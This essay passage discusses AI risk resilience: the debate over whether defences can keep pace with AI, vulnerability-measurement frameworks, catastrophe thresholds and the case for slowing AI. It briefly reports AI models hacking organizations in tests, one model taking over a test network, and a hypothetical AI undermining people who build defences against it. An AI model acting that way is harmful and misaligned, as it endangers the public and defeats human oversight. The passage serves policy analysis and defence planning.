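In the discussion of Buterin's essay that followed Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky, who had not yet read the essay, objected more generally to the hope that defensive AI will always stay ahead of destructive AI if AI improves gradually. He asked where the AI was that talks people out of psychosis caused by AI, and why nobody had built it before the problem appeared. He added that even after Covid-19, governments had not shut down gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, let alone invested massively in fast defences against the next threat.

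Despite his examples, defences can come first, as they did with the computer repairs made before the year 2000. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could not distinguish 2000 from 1900. Companies and governments around the world spent years finding and fixing these programs, and there were few serious failures when the date arrived. People still argue about how much of this the repairs explain, since some countries that did far less also had little trouble. But organizations clearly did a lot of expensive work to prevent a disaster that had not yet happened.

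The year 2000 problem was unusually well suited to preparation, though. Everyone knew the date, and no manager could postpone it. Organizations could test their software by setting the clock forward. An organization that did nothing would suffer directly, and no adversary was looking for the programs it had missed. The dangers from AI, by contrast, have no fixed date, an attacker may choose a method nobody has tested for, and much of the harm from one organization's neglect may fall on other people.

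Bengio and colleagues give a similar reason for expecting too little investment in resilience: its benefits are so widely shared that nobody has enough incentive to pay for it. They note that the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include resilience to AI, and that AISI has offered grants totalling up to £4 million for protecting societal systems. By comparison, pledges for OpenAI's Stargate project alone total $500 billion over four years for AI infrastructure. More money might not solve the problem, because they also found little evidence about which measures work against AI risks.

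Britain's response in 2026 counts somewhat against Yudkowsky's view. The government announced plans in October after AI models had hacked organizations during tests, and none of those hacks was a catastrophe. But its response still consisted mostly of plans.

Defenders may also have to wait for the technology they need. Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of *AI 2027*, starting with defences that people could begin building at once and continuing to 2035. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to make the timing work. For example, nobody might be able to build good tools against AI persuasion until 2028, when the leading company and its AI might already be undermining anyone who tried to build them. He agreed that people will have more time to develop and install defences if powerful AI takes longer to arrive.

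### Measuring vulnerability

Governments could direct this work better if they could measure how vulnerable they are. The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework of Gandhi and colleagues attempts this with indicators of vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. So far it covers cyber, chemical and biological attacks. Where direct measurements don't exist, it uses substitutes, such as the infant mortality rate for the health of the population or the number of developers on GitHub for the supply of security experts.

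Their trial assessment of Australia included these results:

| Indicator | Category | Australia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital beds per 1,000 people | Vulnerability | 2.5 | 4.6 on average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries |
| Businesses with ten or more staff that suffered cyberattacks | Vulnerability | 30.5% | 19.5% on average in the OECD |
| Health supply chain, including stockpiles | Coping capacity | 61.1% on a global index | 15th in the world |
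| Government bodies that met the required security practices in 2024 | Adaptive capacity | 15% | None given |
| National cybersecurity, as rated by a UN agency | Adaptive capacity | Top tier | Ranked with the world's role models |

The last two rows show that the picture depends heavily on the indicator. Australia is among the best countries for cybersecurity by one measure, but by the other, 85 per cent of its government bodies fail to meet the country's own requirements. A country can have excellent laws and plans that most of its departments don't follow. For an attacker looking for an easy target, the 15 per cent compliance rate is probably more informative.

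Some of the information was also old. The health scores rely on a 2021 index, which recorded that Australia didn't require companies to screen the DNA they sold. The framework also describes a country at a single point in time, so it can't show whether defences are improving as fast as AI. Repeating the assessment every six months would help if governments published new data that often.

Assessing more countries in the same way would at least allow comparisons. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) examined how ready 24 countries were to govern advanced AI, using 22 indicators and public information up to August 2026. But it warns against treating the results as a ranking, and a country with good AI policies could still have badly defended hospitals.

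A country's vulnerability depends partly on what companies sell to it. In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) adapted the framework to companies that deploy AI agents. Their 16 indicators include how much an agent may do without approval, how quickly people can stop it, and whether the company publicly reports incidents. As a trial, they looked for evidence on each indicator in 21 public documents from Microsoft.

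The documents covered resilience best where it suited Microsoft's product strategy, for example in security products and in controls that tie each agent to a verified identity. They were weaker on commitments that could be costly, such as emergency shutdowns, compensation for people harmed and disclosure of incidents. Simons and colleagues note that they measured what Microsoft discloses, which may differ from what it does, and that one company can't represent the whole industry. They suggest checking whether companies that do well on the indicators have fewer or less serious incidents. Until someone checks, it is unclear whether a good score means a safer society.

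### Why nobody can give the threshold as a number

Researchers can sometimes estimate how capable an AI must be to take over one small system. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to take over the Zero Energy network and GPT-6 Astra succeeded, so the capability needed, given the starting access in that test and no security team, lies between those of the two models.

Doing the same for a catastrophe would be far harder. Researchers would need a common scale for skills as different as hacking, laboratory work and persuasion, and would have to allow for the AI's access, helpers and copies. Their estimate would still leave out any route to catastrophe they hadn't listed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that emergency planning has the same problem, since it is difficult to prepare for unknown incidents.

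Engineers can estimate how much shaking a type of building will survive because earthquakes have destroyed many buildings of that type. There is no similar record of AI catastrophes, and nobody can cause one as an experiment. The absence of a catastrophe so far suggests that existing models are below the threshold, or at least that using them to kill ten million people isn't easy. But this is weak evidence, because perhaps nobody with the necessary access has tried.

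Gandhi and colleagues' framework can't supply the missing number because there is no known way to convert hospital beds and stockpiles into a level of AI capability. They considered including loss of control of AI but left it out because researchers had not yet defined it well enough to assess a country's capacity to deal with it.

Governments can harden society without knowing exactly how capable an AI must be to cause catastrophe, just as they can see that the lowest part of a flood wall needs work without knowing exactly how high the next flood will be. But it is much harder to decide when to stop hardening, or to tell an AI company that a particular model is safe to release because the world is ready for it.

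### Slowing AI down

The other way to gain time is to make AI improve more slowly. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "an extra year or two". The delay formula gives some idea of how much this could be worth. To gain $\Delta$ months by hardening, defenders would have to make the easiest route

$$k = 2^{\Delta/T}$$

times as long. If task length doubles every 4 months, one extra year is worth as much as making the route 8 times as long, and two years as much as making it 64 times as long. With METR's 89-day doubling, the figures are about 17 and 295.

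Unlike hardening, a slowdown also delays AI on every route to catastrophe at once, including routes nobody has listed. People who doubt that hardening can work against a superintelligence therefore have a good reason to prefer a slowdown.

But a slowdown alone doesn't raise the threshold. The threshold could even fall if companies spent the year connecting existing models to more power stations and hospitals.

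The benefit would also depend on who slowed down. AISI regards the gap between the best closed models and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. If only the leading companies stopped, and open-weight developers kept improving at the same rate, the open models would catch up at hacking within four to seven months. Continuing the pause after that would do little to delay misuse. Open-weight developers might also slow down if they rely on the leaders' models for training data, but defenders couldn't count on it.

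People might not spend the time on hardening. Companies would still have more to gain from selling AI than from protecting strangers. A year without new models might also make the danger seem less urgent, and legislators who are already slow to act could become slower. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* says that work on the cyberthreats that followed Mythos Preview is crucial preparation for the next generation of threats, but the same staff would need to keep doing that work after news coverage had faded.

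Experience with the year 2000 computer bug suggests that a slowdown would be more useful with a fixed end date and a list of work to finish by then. Governments could set deadlines for hospitals to take unrepairable equipment offline and for every DNA supplier to screen its orders. They could also delay some new AI releases until this work was done, but companies and rival countries would then have a reason to declare it finished early.

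Much of the work of hardening doesn't need better AI, though slowing AI could delay defences that do, such as the medicines Buterin hopes for. British officials found the 400 flaws with existing models, and defenders could spend an extra year using those models on the software of organizations with no security staff. A year would not be long enough to replace most old hospital equipment or clean the air in a country's public buildings.
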